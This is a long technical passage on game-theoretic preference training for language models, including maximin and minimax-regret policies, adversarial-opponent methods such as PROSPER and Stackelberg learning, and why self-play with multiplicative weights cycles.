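A developer may have no good basis for choosing the weights in a mixture, which determine how much each opponent matters. An alternative is to drop the weights and look for the policy whose lowest win rate over a set of opponents is as high as possible. This maximin policy is guaranteed to win at least that often against every opponent in the set.

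### The linear program

Suppose the set contains opponents μ₁ to μₖ, and the developer has measured the win rate w(y; μⱼ) of every candidate response y against each of them. The maximin policy is the choice of probabilities π(y) that solves this problem:

maximize v, subject to Σ π(y) × w(y; μⱼ) ≥ v for every opponent j,

where the sum runs over the candidates and the probabilities add up to 1. The objective and the constraints are all linear, so ordinary linear programming software finds the answer.

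In the earlier example, suppose one opponent always writes the flashy answer X and another always writes the weak answer W. The solid answer S wins 60% of the time against the first and 80% against the second, so its worst-case win rate is 60%. X wins 50% and 95%, so its worst-case win rate is 50%. Mixing some X into S lowers the win rate against the first opponent, which is the worst case for S, so the maximin policy always writes S.

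In the cycle where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 80%, suppose the opponents are A and B. A policy that writes A with probability a and C otherwise wins 0.8 − 0.3a against A and 0.4 + 0.3a against B. At a = 2/3, both win rates are 0.6. No policy can guarantee more than 0.6, because an opponent that writes A half the time and B half the time loses 60% of the time to A or C and 40% of the time to B.

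That half-and-half opponent solves the dual problem of choosing the weights on the opponents that minimize the best response's win rate. The maximin policy is always a best response to this hardest mixture, but training against the mixture isn't enough to find it. Always writing A and always writing C are also best responses to it, and they guarantee win rates of only 0.5 and 0.4. With a KL penalty, a policy trained against the mixture would write A and C in whatever proportion the KL reference does.

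### How the answer depends on the set

| Opponents in the set | Maximin policy | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| W | always X | 0.95 |
| X and W | always S | 0.60 |
| S, X and W | always S | 0.50 |
| A | always C | 0.80 |
| A and B | 2/3 A, 1/3 C | 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 1/6 A, 1/2 B, 1/3 C | 0.50 |

The last row is the equilibrium policy for the cycle. In a three-way cycle, each response's equilibrium weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.1 between B and C, 0.3 between C and A, and 0.2 between A and B, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2.

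Adding an opponent to the set can lower the guarantee but never raise it. If the candidates include every response that the opponents write, the guarantee is at least one half, because an equilibrium policy over those candidates wins at least half its comparisons with each opponent. Adding a copy of an opponent, or a mixture of opponents already in the set, changes neither the guarantee nor the policies that achieve it. This is an advantage over maximizing the average win rate, where a second copy of W can put X ahead of S.

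The guarantee covers only opponents in the set. The policy that writes A two thirds of the time and C one third of the time wins at least 60% of its comparisons with A and with B, but only 30% of those with C. Someone who left C out of the set, perhaps because no available model wrote it yet, would see the policy comfortably beat every opponent in it, even though its exploitability is 0.2.

Including every opponent also has a drawback. Suppose the developer adds a model so strong that every candidate loses to it at least 95% of the time. The lowest win rate is then always the one against that model, so the other opponents have no effect on the maximin policy. The policy is optimized against the opponent for which win rates are all close to zero and the candidates are hardest to tell apart.

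### Minimizing the largest regret

A policy's regret against an opponent is the highest win rate that any response has against that opponent, minus the policy's own. Minimizing the largest regret over the set is also a linear program, with the constraint

(best win rate against μⱼ) − Σ π(y) × w(y; μⱼ) ≤ r for every opponent j,

and r as the quantity to minimize. The very strong opponent no longer dominates, since no policy can have a regret of more than 5 points against it.

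The best win rate is 0.6 against X (by S) and 0.95 against W (by X). A policy that writes S with probability s and X otherwise falls short of these by 0.1 × (1 − s) against X and 0.15 × s against W. These regrets are equal at s = 0.4, so the policy with the smallest maximum regret writes S 40% of the time, and its regret is 0.06 against both opponents. Its win rate is 0.54 against X and 0.89 against W, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 for always writing S. Which policy is better depends on whether the developer cares more about the lowest win rate or the largest regret.

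Awkwardly, the minimax-regret policy can also change when a response nobody should write becomes available. Suppose a gimmick becomes available that always beats W and always loses to X. The best win rate against W rises from 0.95 to 1, and the minimax-regret policy now writes S 20% of the time instead of 40%, though it never writes the gimmick. The maximin policy still always writes S.

### From voting theory to language models

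When the set contains every response, the maximin policy is the equilibrium policy. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to papers on voting theory by Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984), where it appears as the maximal lottery. Dudík and colleagues (2015) called it the von Neumann winner and used it for dueling bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Munos and colleagues then made it a training target for language models. The previous section gave its guarantee on users' average value.

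A language model has too many possible responses for a linear program, so training has to search for the worst opponent in some other way. One option is to train a second model as the adversary. That is expensive, and an unrestricted adversary may also find odd responses that no real competitor would write. Three recent methods restrict the adversary instead, each differently. (A later section covers algorithms that reach the equilibrium by self-play.)

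### An adversary that stays near a reference and picks the criterion

PROSPER, the method in *Back to Blackwell*, is for judges that score responses on several criteria, such as the items of a checklist. Let P_k be the preference probability on criterion k. The adversary chooses the criterion and its own policy π′, and pays a penalty of β × KL(π′, π_ref) for moving away from a reference policy. The trained policy maximizes the lowest value the adversary can reach:

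win rate of π against π′ on criterion k + β × KL(π′, π_ref).

The adversary needs no training, because its best choice has a formula. For a given criterion, it writes each response y′ with probability proportional to

π_ref(y′) × exp(−(win rate of π against y′)/β).

In other words, the adversary writes what the reference writes, with more weight on whatever beats the current policy. Substituting this back gives the value of π on that criterion:

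−β × log(average over y′ from π_ref of exp(−(win rate of π against y′)/β)).

When β is very large, the adversary can't move away from the reference, so the value is the ordinary win rate against the reference. When β is very small, the value is the lowest win rate against any single response that the reference can produce.

The previous section's starting model writes S, X and W with probabilities 10%, 20% and 70%. Against that model, X wins 80.5% of the time and S wins 73%. But with β = 0.1 and a single criterion, a policy that always writes X faces an adversary that writes S 57% of the time, X 42% and W 2%, and its value is 0.57. Always writing S has a value of 0.66, the maximum. The best policy always writes S when β is below about 0.19, always writes X when β is above about 0.39, and mixes them in between. So β matters as much as the share of W does in a mixture, and a developer still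 has to choose it.

When the adversary chooses the criterion as well as the opposing policy, it can matter which side commits first. Suppose raters prefer a to b with probability 0.9 for accuracy and b to a with probability 0.9 for brevity. A policy that writes each half the time wins only 30% of its comparisons with a on accuracy and with b on brevity, and no policy that commits first can guarantee more. If the adversary had to announce its criterion and policy first, the trained policy could copy the adversary's policy and win half. Von Neumann's theorem implies that the order doesn't matter with a single criterion, but this no longer holds when there are several. Self-play then no longer finds the policy with the best worst-case win rate, because any policy wins half of its comparisons with itself on every criterion.

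One round of PROSPER works as follows:

1. The current policy and the reference each write a few responses to a prompt.
2. The judge compares them on every criterion, and the method finds the criterion on which the policy's value is lowest.
3. Each response gets a score equal to its average preference probability against the reference's samples on that criterion, with more weight on the samples that the policy handles worst.
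4. A regression step changes the log-probabilities of pairs of responses in proportion to the differences between their scores.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the value of at least one of the policies is within two error terms of the optimum. The first is of order √(1/T), and the second grows with the regression error and with how rarely the reference produces the responses that the best policy needs. The theorem doesn't identify which round produced the good policy. It also bounds the penalized value, so a policy that meets the guarantee may still lose badly to an opponent far from the reference.

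Zhang, Yu and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge. They compared PROSPER with RLCF, which combines the checklist scores into one reward, and with two simpler versions of PROSPER, one that keeps the reference as a fixed opponent and one that asks the judge for a single overall verdict.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
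|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Fixed opponent, several criteria | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| Adversarial opponent, one verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The adversarial opponent adds about 4 points over the fixed one on AlpacaEval and 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, though the 1.6-point gain is within the noise for a benchmark that size. Choosing among criteria adds 5 points on Arena-Hard and nothing on AlpacaEval. The fixed-opponent version scored higher on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, with 73.8 against PROSPER's 69.5.

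The adversary in these runs was also weak. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used two samples from the reference for each estimate, so on any prompt the adversary could only shift weight between two responses. The gain over a fixed opponent is encouraging given this limit, but it doesn't show how the method performs against the hardest response to beat that the reference could write.

### An adversary that answers second

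*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the adversary more information instead. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first. One policy, the Leader, writes a response, and a second policy, the Follower, reads it and writes another that should beat it. The Leader is trained to lose as rarely as possible, and KL penalties keep each policy close to its own reference policy.

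Because the Follower sees the Leader's response before answering, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing and can do best by always writing the response with the highest worst-case win rate. In the cycle of A, B and C, the worst-case win rates are 20% for A, 30% for B and 40% for C, so the Leader writes C, the Follower answers B, and the Leader wins 40% of the time. The equilibrium policy would win only 32% on average against the same Follower. If the Follower could see only the Leader's policy, and not the response drawn from it, the order of play wouldn't matter and the equilibrium policy would be best. It guarantees a 50% win rate against an opponent who can't see the response, while always writing C guarantees 40%.

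The Leader lowers its guaranteed win rate by 10 points by committing to one answer. This is worthwhile only where consistency matters or where someone can respond to what the model wrote. Pásztor and colleagues point out that users who want consistent answers may dislike an equilibrium policy that varies its answers at random.

The Follower is also used to revise answers. Suppose three equal groups of users have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and a user from the first group keeps asking until A appears. Independent draws from the equilibrium policy produce A within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. If the Leader's first answer is random and each later answer is the Follower's reply to the previous one, the figures are 67% and 100%. Most of that advantage comes from never repeating an answer, since a model that drew without replacement would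 do equally well in this example.

The algorithm, StackelbergGDA, takes gradient steps for both policies at once, with larger steps for the Follower so that it keeps up with the Leader. One network plays both roles. As the Follower, it receives the Leader's answer in the conversation, followed by a request to improve it. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one solution if both penalties are positive and the Leader's reference gives every response nonzero probability. Their convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies during training, not the final policy.

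They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings on five attributes, and compared it with models trained by conventional RLHF and by the game-based method of Munos and colleagues. The scores are average preference probabilities from the same model that supplied the training signal.

| Average preference for | over the starting model | over conventional RLHF | over the equilibrium method | over the Leader |
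|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium method | 72% | 61% | – | 50% |
| Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% | – |
| Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% | 61% |

The Leader does as well as the equilibrium method, as one would expect on prompts where some response beats all the others, since the two solutions then coincide. The Follower does better, but its method requires writing two answers instead of one. For a fairer comparison, Pásztor and colleagues also asked the other models for a second answer. The equilibrium method's revision beat its original answer 49% of the time, and the starting model's did so 55% of the time. The Follower's answer beat the Leader's 61% of the time, and it improved on the equilibrium method's answers equally often. Training a model to respond to a visible answer therefore teaches it something that asking it to improve an answer doesn't bring out.

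A larger run started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower, compared with 33.4% for a DPO version of the same starting model. Without length control, the DPO version had the highest win rate, at 40.2%, compared with 25.6% for the Leader and 34.5% for the Follower. The Follower also followed checkable instructions less well than the starting model, scoring 61.9 against 67.5. The starting model scored only 59.9 when it played the Follower's role, so all of that drop was there before this training.

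### Discounting lucky draws from the opponent

Risk-sensitive games keep the opponent equal to the current policy and change how a response's results against it add up. A win rate averages P(y, y′) over the opponent's responses, so a response that beats most of them easily and loses to a few gets the same credit as one that does moderately well against all. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the average with a risk measure that gives the bad matchups more weight. They use two. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the worst share α of the matchups. Entropic risk is

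−(1/λ) × log(average over y′ from μ of exp(−λ × P(y, y′))),

which approaches the ordinary average when λ is near zero and the single worst matchup when λ is large.

Against the starting model, which writes S, X and W with probabilities 10%, 20% and 70%, X has a higher average win rate than S. CVaR at α = 0.25 averages over only the worst quarter of comparisons, which consists of the 10% with S and three quarters of the 20% with X. This excludes the easy wins over W, so S scores 0.56 and X scores 0.46.

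PROSPER uses the entropic formula with λ = 1/β. The Leader's objective in the Stackelberg game is the same, apart from the Leader's own penalty, because a Follower with a KL penalty reweights its reference in the same way. PROSPER's adversary reacts to the whole policy, whereas the Follower reacts to one response, and both start from a fixed reference. In the risk-sensitive game, an imaginary adversary reacts to each response separately and starts from the current policy.

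The risk-averse solution can therefore be beaten. In the cycle, suppose everyone plays the equilibrium mixture and judges responses by the worst half of their matchups. A then scores 0.30, B 0.43 and C 0.40, so players would move towards B and settle on a mixture that is somewhat exploitable. Risk aversion gives up part of the guarantee on average results in return for protection against the worst matchups.

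Horwitz and colleagues prove that training remains manageable. The risk measure, though nonlinear, preserves the symmetry that lets one policy serve as both players, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk, and P(a, b) and P(b, a) differ from a symmetric payoff only by a constant. If the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the risk measure's distortion, the game has a unique solution, and extragradient, a two-step gradient method, converges to it at a geometric rate.

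Estimating risk from a few samples adds a bias that more training doesn't remove. For example, if win rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst quarter would average 0.125, but the lowest two of eight draws would average 0.167. With m draws per estimate, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Horwitz and colleagues add a second, faster process that estimates the bias and subtracts it. In a small simulated game with 15 draws, this cut the final squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

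The language model experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A trained policy wins a comparison only if the judge prefers its response and a second model rates it less harmful. The evaluation used eight opponents. Five were the starting model at its normal sampling temperature and at four others, and three were other chat models, two from the Qwen family and SmolLM2.

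The results by opponent are more informative than the pooled ones:

- On randomly chosen prompts, the entropic version won 82.2% against the starting model and 99.2% against what the paper calls the strongest temperature variant. A rate that high suggests near-gibberish from a high temperature, which any decent response beats.
- On the most dangerous prompts, the entropic version won at least 80% against every opponent. The starting model and an existing game-trained model won as little as 20% to 35% against several of them.
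- Against the high-temperature opponents, every method's results on the worst quarter of prompts were close to its average. Against the outside chat models and the low-temperature opponents they fell to between 0.4 and 0.8 of the average, and the risk-averse versions fell least.

The main claim is that risk aversion improves the worst cases without lowering the average. On the worst eighth of random prompts, the entropic version won 37.1%, compared with 27.1% for the best comparable version without risk aversion. This comparison is weak because the risk-averse versions scored each response against eight opponent samples and the baseline used one, so the extra samples may explain some of the gain. When Horwitz and colleagues compared the risk-averse versions with others that also used eight samples, the two groups were largely indistinguishable on random prompts and differed only on the harder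 sets. Each set has about 100 prompts, so the worst eighth is about a dozen prompts.

The tail in the evaluation also differs from the tail in training. Training discounts lucky draws of the opponent's response to a single prompt, while the evaluation measures performance on the worst prompts, pooled over all eight opponents. A gain in training therefore need not carry over to the evaluation. With four of the five risk settings, the average gain on the worst quarter of prompts was 2 points or less, and on some sets of prompts it was negative.

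### What worst-case play gives up

A policy that no opponent beats may only tie with all of them. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy wins exactly half its comparisons with each of A, B and C, and so with any mixture of them. Against an opponent that always writes A, a policy that always writes C wins 80%, so the equilibrium policy gives up 30 percentage points. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), which studies poker, defines this loss as the difference between a best response's result against the opponent and the equilibrium's guaranteed result. Equilibrium play in Kuhn poker likewise gave up most of its possible winnings against the folder.

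A best response to one opponent can be risky if the opponent changes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) summarizes 2007 poker tests by Johanson and colleagues, in which strategies tuned to one opponent did very well against it and poorly against others.

Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response as a compromise between equilibrium play and the best response to a model of the opponent. The player assumes that the opponent follows a fixed model with probability p and otherwise plays freely to win. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game with two copies of the original, where chance picks the copy and only the opponent knows which. The restricted Nash response is the player's equilibrium strategy in that game. It is ordinary equilibrium play at p = 0 and the best response to the model at p = 1.

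Applied to the cycle, with a model in which the opponent always writes A, the response passes through three stages:

| Probability p that the opponent always writes A | Restricted response | Win rate against A | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/6 | 1/6 A, 1/2 B, 1/3 C | 50% | 50% |
| between 1/6 and 1/2 | 1/6 A, 5/6 C | 75% | 45% |
| above 1/2 | always C | 80% | 40% |

Giving up the first 5 points of the guaranteed win rate adds 25 points against A, and giving up the next 5 adds only 5 more. A small departure from equilibrium can therefore gain a lot, so a developer who is only moderately sure of the opponent should take the middle row. With S, X and W, and a model in which the opponent always writes W, the response switches directly from always S to always X when p passes 40%, the same threshold as in a mixture.

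For a language model, the fixed opponent model could be the measured responses of a rival that users are likely to compare it with, and p could be the developer's confidence that the rival will stay the same. The survey reports that the method needs many observations and can overfit the model of the opponent. The data-biased response, a successor from 2009, addresses this by applying the restriction separately at each decision point.

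*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies a player who can adapt while facing the same opponent over T rounds. Equilibrium play never loses on average. A standard adaptive method does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, so it wins an amount proportional to T against a weak fixed opponent, but it can lose an amount that grows like √T against a strong one. The paper's method loses at most 1 in expectation, however long the game lasts, and still wins in proportion to T when the opponent is exploitable.

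The method plays a blend of the equilibrium and an adaptive strategy, starting with nearly all the weight on the equilibrium. Whenever some fixed strategy would have done much better than the equilibrium so far, the method doubles the weight on the adaptive strategy and restarts it. The small initial weight limits the possible loss, and by each doubling the adaptive strategy has gained enough to cover what it could lose at the higher weight.

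The guarantee can increase the method's shortfall from the best fixed strategy, depending on δ, the lowest probability that the equilibrium gives any response. Müller and colleagues prove that this shortfall is at most of order √T/δ, and that any method with a constant risk must fall short by at least about √(T/δ) in some cases. In the cycle, δ is 1/6. With the paper's constants and a million rounds against an opponent who always writes A, the method would take about 830,000 rounds to move all its weight off the equilibrium.

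The method never writes a response that has zero probability in the equilibrium. In the example with S, X and W, the equilibrium strategy is always S, so the method always writes S and misses the extra 15 points that X would win against W. An earlier result by Lattimore (2015) implies that a player who learns only from its own outcomes can't avoid this. If its safe strategy is a single response, it can't keep its risk constant and also be sure of approaching the best response to a weak opponent.

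## Why training against the latest policy can cycle

Self-play doesn't need the adversary or list of opponents that the previous section's methods require, because the opponent is the latest version of the model being trained. Every round therefore starts at a win rate of 50%, where the training signal is strongest, and the opponent can't fall behind. Self-play also takes little compute, since responses sampled from the model can serve on both sides of the comparison. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a curriculum, in which the reward changes a little each time the policy does.

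Self-play can also correct the result of training against a weak opponent. Suppose we start with the earlier model, which mostly writes the weak answer W, and each round trains the policy all the way to a best response. The first round leads to the flashy answer X. The best response to X is the solid answer S, and the best response to S is S itself, so training stays there. If the weak opponent had been fixed, the policy would have stayed at X.

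### A loop in which every step is a win

The same procedure fails on the cycle in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 80%.

| Round | Policy | Win rate against the previous policy | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | always A | – | C, which wins 80% |
| 1 | always C | 80% | B, which wins 60% |
| 2 | always B | 60% | A, which wins 70% |
| 3 | always A | 70% | C, which wins 80% |

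Each new policy beats the one before it, yet after three rounds the policy is back where it began. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see steady progress. The odds of each new policy beating its predecessor are 4, 1.5 and 2.33, which multiply to 14, so under the Bradley–Terry model the round 3 policy should beat the starting policy 93% of the time. The true figure is 50%, because they are the same policy. An Elo rating built from these comparisons would rise by about 458 points every three rounds.

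The loop can also miss a response that beats every other response. Suppose a response D beats A, B and C 55% of the time each. D is a Condorcet winner, and always writing D is the equilibrium policy. But C still has the highest win rate against A, at 80% compared with D's 55%, and the best responses to B and C don't change either. A policy that started at A would therefore never learn to write D.

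Averaging the policies of one lap gives an equal mixture of A, B and C, since the loop spends one round at each. C beats that mixture 56.7% of the time. The mixture is less exploitable than any single policy in the loop, but it differs from the equilibrium found earlier with a linear program, which is 1/6 A, 1/2 B and 1/3 C. More laps don't bring the average closer to that equilibrium.

### Best responses to the whole past

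In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each round's policy is a best response to the average of all past policies, not only to the latest one. Munos and colleagues cite the proof that this average converges to an equilibrium in games like this one.

In the cycle without D, starting from A and keeping the current response whenever two tie, fictitious play produces C for six rounds, B for twelve and then A for six. The runs get longer over time because each new policy shifts the average by less. After 100 policies, the average is 19% A, 42% B and 39% C, and the strongest opponent wins against it 51.5% of the time. After 1,000 policies, the average is 17% A, 46% B and 37% C, and the strongest opponent wins 50.45% of the time.

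The latest policy never converges, and it always gives a single response that is as exploitable as the others in the cycle. Only the average of the policies over training becomes less exploitable, and sampling from that average during training requires storing every past model.

### How strong a fixed penalty has to be

In practice, training rarely reaches a best response, because a KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy. Whether the penalty prevents cycling depends on its strength, τ.

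The calculation is simplest for an even cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 1/2 + m each, and for a KL reference that writes all three equally often. Each round, the policy becomes the penalized optimum against the latest policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(w(y; π_t)/τ).

Writing each response a third of the time is the equilibrium, and the update leaves it unchanged. Now suppose the policy is slightly off, with probabilities 1/3 + a, 1/3 + b and 1/3 + c, where a + b + c = 0. The win rates of A, B and C against it are

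1/2 + m(b − c), 1/2 + m(c − a) and 1/2 + m(a − b).

For small deviations, exp(x) is about 1 + x, so the new deviations are

a′ = m(b − c)/(3τ), b′ = m(c − a)/(3τ), c′ = m(a − b)/(3τ).

Because a + b + c = 0, the squares of (b − c), (c − a) and (a − b) add up to 3(a² + b² + c²). The total size of the deviation, √(a² + b² + c²), is therefore multiplied by

m/(√3 × τ)

in every round. The direction also makes a quarter turn each time. An excess of A leads to an excess of C at B's expense, then to a shortage of A, then to an excess of B at C's expense, and after four rounds A is in excess again.

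The deviation shrinks only if τ is larger than m/√3, which is about 0.115 for m = 0.2. At τ = 0.15, each round multiplies the deviation by 0.77, and ten rounds reduce it to about 7% of its original size. At τ = 0.1, the factor is 1.15, and the policy moves away from the equilibrium until the deviations are too large for the approximation. When the updates are calculated exactly, starting from a policy that always chooses A, the policy keeps rotating. From the fourth round to the sixteenth, its most common response has a share of 47% to 65%, and the strongest opponent wins 55% to 59% of the time.

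The threshold describes only what happens near the equilibrium. If τ is above a cruder bound of m × √3/2, or about 0.173 here, the exact update brings any two policies closer together, so the process converges from every starting point.

When the cycle is uneven, the penalty that stops the rotation also keeps the policy away from the equilibrium. In the original cycle of A, B and C, whose margins average 0.2, the same method gives a threshold of about 0.11. With τ = 0.2 and the same uniform reference, the policy settles at roughly 25% A, 33% B and 42% C, and C beats this mixture 54% of the time.

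A small τ also hinders exploration. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) shows that the losses of standard iterative training can grow exponentially with 1/τ, probably because the update divides win rates by τ in its exponent. At τ = 0.1, if one response's win rate against the latest policy is 50 points lower than another's, the update makes the first response 148 times rarer relative to the second. Training then gathers very little data on the first response, even though it might be valuable against later opponents.

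### A reference that moves with the policy

In many self-play methods the KL reference is also the latest policy, so the penalty limits the size of each step but doesn't pull the policy back to a fixed point. Putting π_t in place of π_ref in the formula, and writing η for 1/τ, gives the multiplicative weights update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × w(y; π_t)).

SPPO, a self-play method for language models, follows this rule in the form given by Huang and colleagues. With η = 1, if one response's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by about 10% per update.

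In the even cycle, each update now keeps the old deviation and adds the quarter-turned one to it. The two are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + η²m²/3) per update. This factor is above 1 for every step size, so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 1 and m = 0.2, the deviation makes a full turn in about 55 updates and grows tenfold in about 350. With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 540 updates, during which the deviation grows by less than 4%.

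A short argument extends this beyond small deviations. Let π\* be an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. Then the change in KL(π\*, π_t) from one update is

log(average over y from π_t of exp(η × w(y; π_t))) − η × (win rate of π\* against π_t).

The last win rate is one half, because every response ties with such an equilibrium. The first term is at least η/2, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the average win rate of π_t against itself is also one half. The KL divergence therefore never falls, and it rises unless all responses have the same win rate against π_t.

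Bailey and Piliouras proved this kind of lower bound for two players in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018). Cheung independently proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (2018) that the process moves towards the boundary, where at any time some strategy has almost no probability. Such strategies can become likely again. When the equilibrium is unique and the step is small enough, at least two probabilities keep rising above a fixed level and falling arbitrarily close to zero.

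The discrete steps cause the drift. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied the continuous-time version, in which the policy changes smoothly. The policy repeatedly passes close to its starting point, without converging or drifting outward. They found the same behaviour for a wide family of regularizers, so replacing KL with another one doesn't stop the cycling by itself.

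Sampling could make matters worse for a language model. In exact arithmetic, a response with a probability of one in a million can recover once the cycle favors it again. But training that draws eight responses to a prompt will almost never see that response, so it will almost never reinforce it. If B disappears from the even cycle, the policy ends up always writing C, because C beats A, even though B would beat C. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies players who learn from sampled play. When a fully mixed equilibrium exists, their strategies are also expected to move away from it, and the expected time to return to any region away from the boundary is infinite.

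### What the average policy guarantees

Although the latest policy spirals outward, the average of all the policies can still approach an equilibrium. This is the main guarantee that Swamy and colleagues prove for self-play preference optimization (SPO). In SPO, the model generates several attempts at a task, a rater or preference model compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of the other attempts it beats. SPO doesn't need a reward model or a second player.

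The guarantee relies on regret over time. After T rounds, regret is the number of extra wins that the best single response, chosen in hindsight, would have had against the same sequence of opponents. An algorithm has no regret if this total grows more slowly than T, whatever the opponents do. Self-play makes the rest of the argument short:

1. In every round the policy plays itself, so it wins half the time.
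2. The best single response in hindsight therefore has an average win rate of 1/2 + regret/T against all the policies so far.
3. Win rates are linear in the opponent, so this is also its win rate against the average policy.

The exploitability of the average policy therefore equals its regret divided by T, which goes to zero for any no-regret algorithm. The three-step loop is not a no-regret algorithm. Always writing C would have won 56.7% of the time, so the regret grows by 0.067 in every round.

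Swamy and colleagues prove the guarantee differently. They imagine two copies of the algorithm playing each other, a setup in which a classic result shows that the averages converge. Because one player's win is the other's loss and both copies start from the same policy, they always make identical moves, so one copy is enough. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the link between regret and the average for a broader class of games with more than two players.

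For multiplicative weights, the exploitability of the average is at most

log(1/p)/(η × T) + η/8,

where p is the starting probability of the response that does best against the average. The second term doesn't shrink with T, so the step size has to be smaller for longer runs, a point Cheung also makes. With three equally likely responses, 1,000 rounds and the best step size, no opponent wins more than 52.4% of the time against the average.

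A language model starts much further away, since it may give any one paragraph-long answer a probability of e^(−50) or less. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 against such an answer would take about 10,000 rounds. After three rounds, which is typical in this literature, the bound is above one half, so it guarantees nothing. Training may do better than the bound, because a neural network that raises the probability of one answer also raises that of similar ones.

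### Why an average is awkward to deploy

To generate a response from the average policy, a developer picks one of the saved versions at random and lets it answer. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 versions need about 1.6 terabytes, and a service would have to keep them all loaded or keep swapping them. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites this storage and computation as a reason to require that the final policy itself converge. In its comparison of methods with guarantees, SPPO's guarantee applies only to the average policy.

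The average also includes the early versions. If three rounds count equally, a third of the answers come from the first policy, which may be much worse than the others on prompts where preferences don't cycle. A developer who tests a model for safety before release would also have to test every version in the mixture.

Averaging the parameters of the saved versions produces a single model, but not the same policy as the mixture of those versions. A network's output isn't linear in its parameters, so the midpoint between a model that always writes A and one that always writes B may write neither. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of past parameters as an approximation. The averaged model beat the latest one 65.9% of the time with their slower-moving average and 48.0% with the faster one. Another option is to train a new model to imitate the mixture, but this requires another training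 run and introduces imitation errors.

Swamy and colleagues' theoretical algorithm returns the average policy, which is a mixture, but their practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data. In the three-step loop, that would be C, which is the least exploitable of the three but still loses to B 60% of the time. Choosing the best policy also requires some opponent or score to judge by, which brings back the problem that self-play was meant to avoid.

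### When the process doesn't cycle

Strong stochastic transitivity rules out these loops, because the same response, a, has the highest win rate against every opponent. A policy trained to an exact best response each round reaches a in the first round and stays there, unless another response ties with it.

With multiplicative weights, the policy changes gradually but in one direction. If y ranks above z, each update multiplies the odds of y over z by exp(η × (w(y; π_t) − w(z; π_t))), which is never below 1. So the share of a never falls. Suppose raters prefer a to z with probability 1/2 + d. Then a's win rate is d higher than z's against an opponent that writes a, and at least as high as z's against an opponent that writes anything else. Against the current policy, a's win rate therefore exceeds z's by at least d × π_t(a). Since π_t(a) never falls below the starting share π₁(a), each round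 multiplies the odds of a over z by at least exp(η × d × π₁(a)).

With a fixed KL reference, the odds of a better response over a worse one can't fall below their value in the reference. If the reference is uniform, the top-ranked response is always the most common, so training can't cycle between different most common responses.

Gradual updates can converge even when preferences are not fully transitive. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that continuous-time learning can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium that always plays one strategy. In a preference game without ties, this means that a Condorcet winner exists. D is a Condorcet winner. The loop of exact best responses never reaches D, but with small steps D's share keeps rising, because D wins more than half the time against any policy that writes something else.

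Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play also converges faster when one policy beats all the others by more than a fixed margin and no other pair is further apart than that margin. The error of the average policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. Whether a language model cycles therefore depends heavily on how many prompts have no clear winner.

### Signs of cycling in trained models

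The clearest rotation in these studies comes from a simulated four-legged robot. Swamy and colleagues defined preferences over where the robot ends up on a flat surface. Each position loses to those in the 45-degree slice in front of it, and within a slice the outer edge is better. Under SPO, the robot's final position moved in full circles during training. Over a whole lap, the final positions match the equilibrium, which spreads evenly over all directions. But at any one moment the policy goes in roughly one direction and loses to positions in the next slice.

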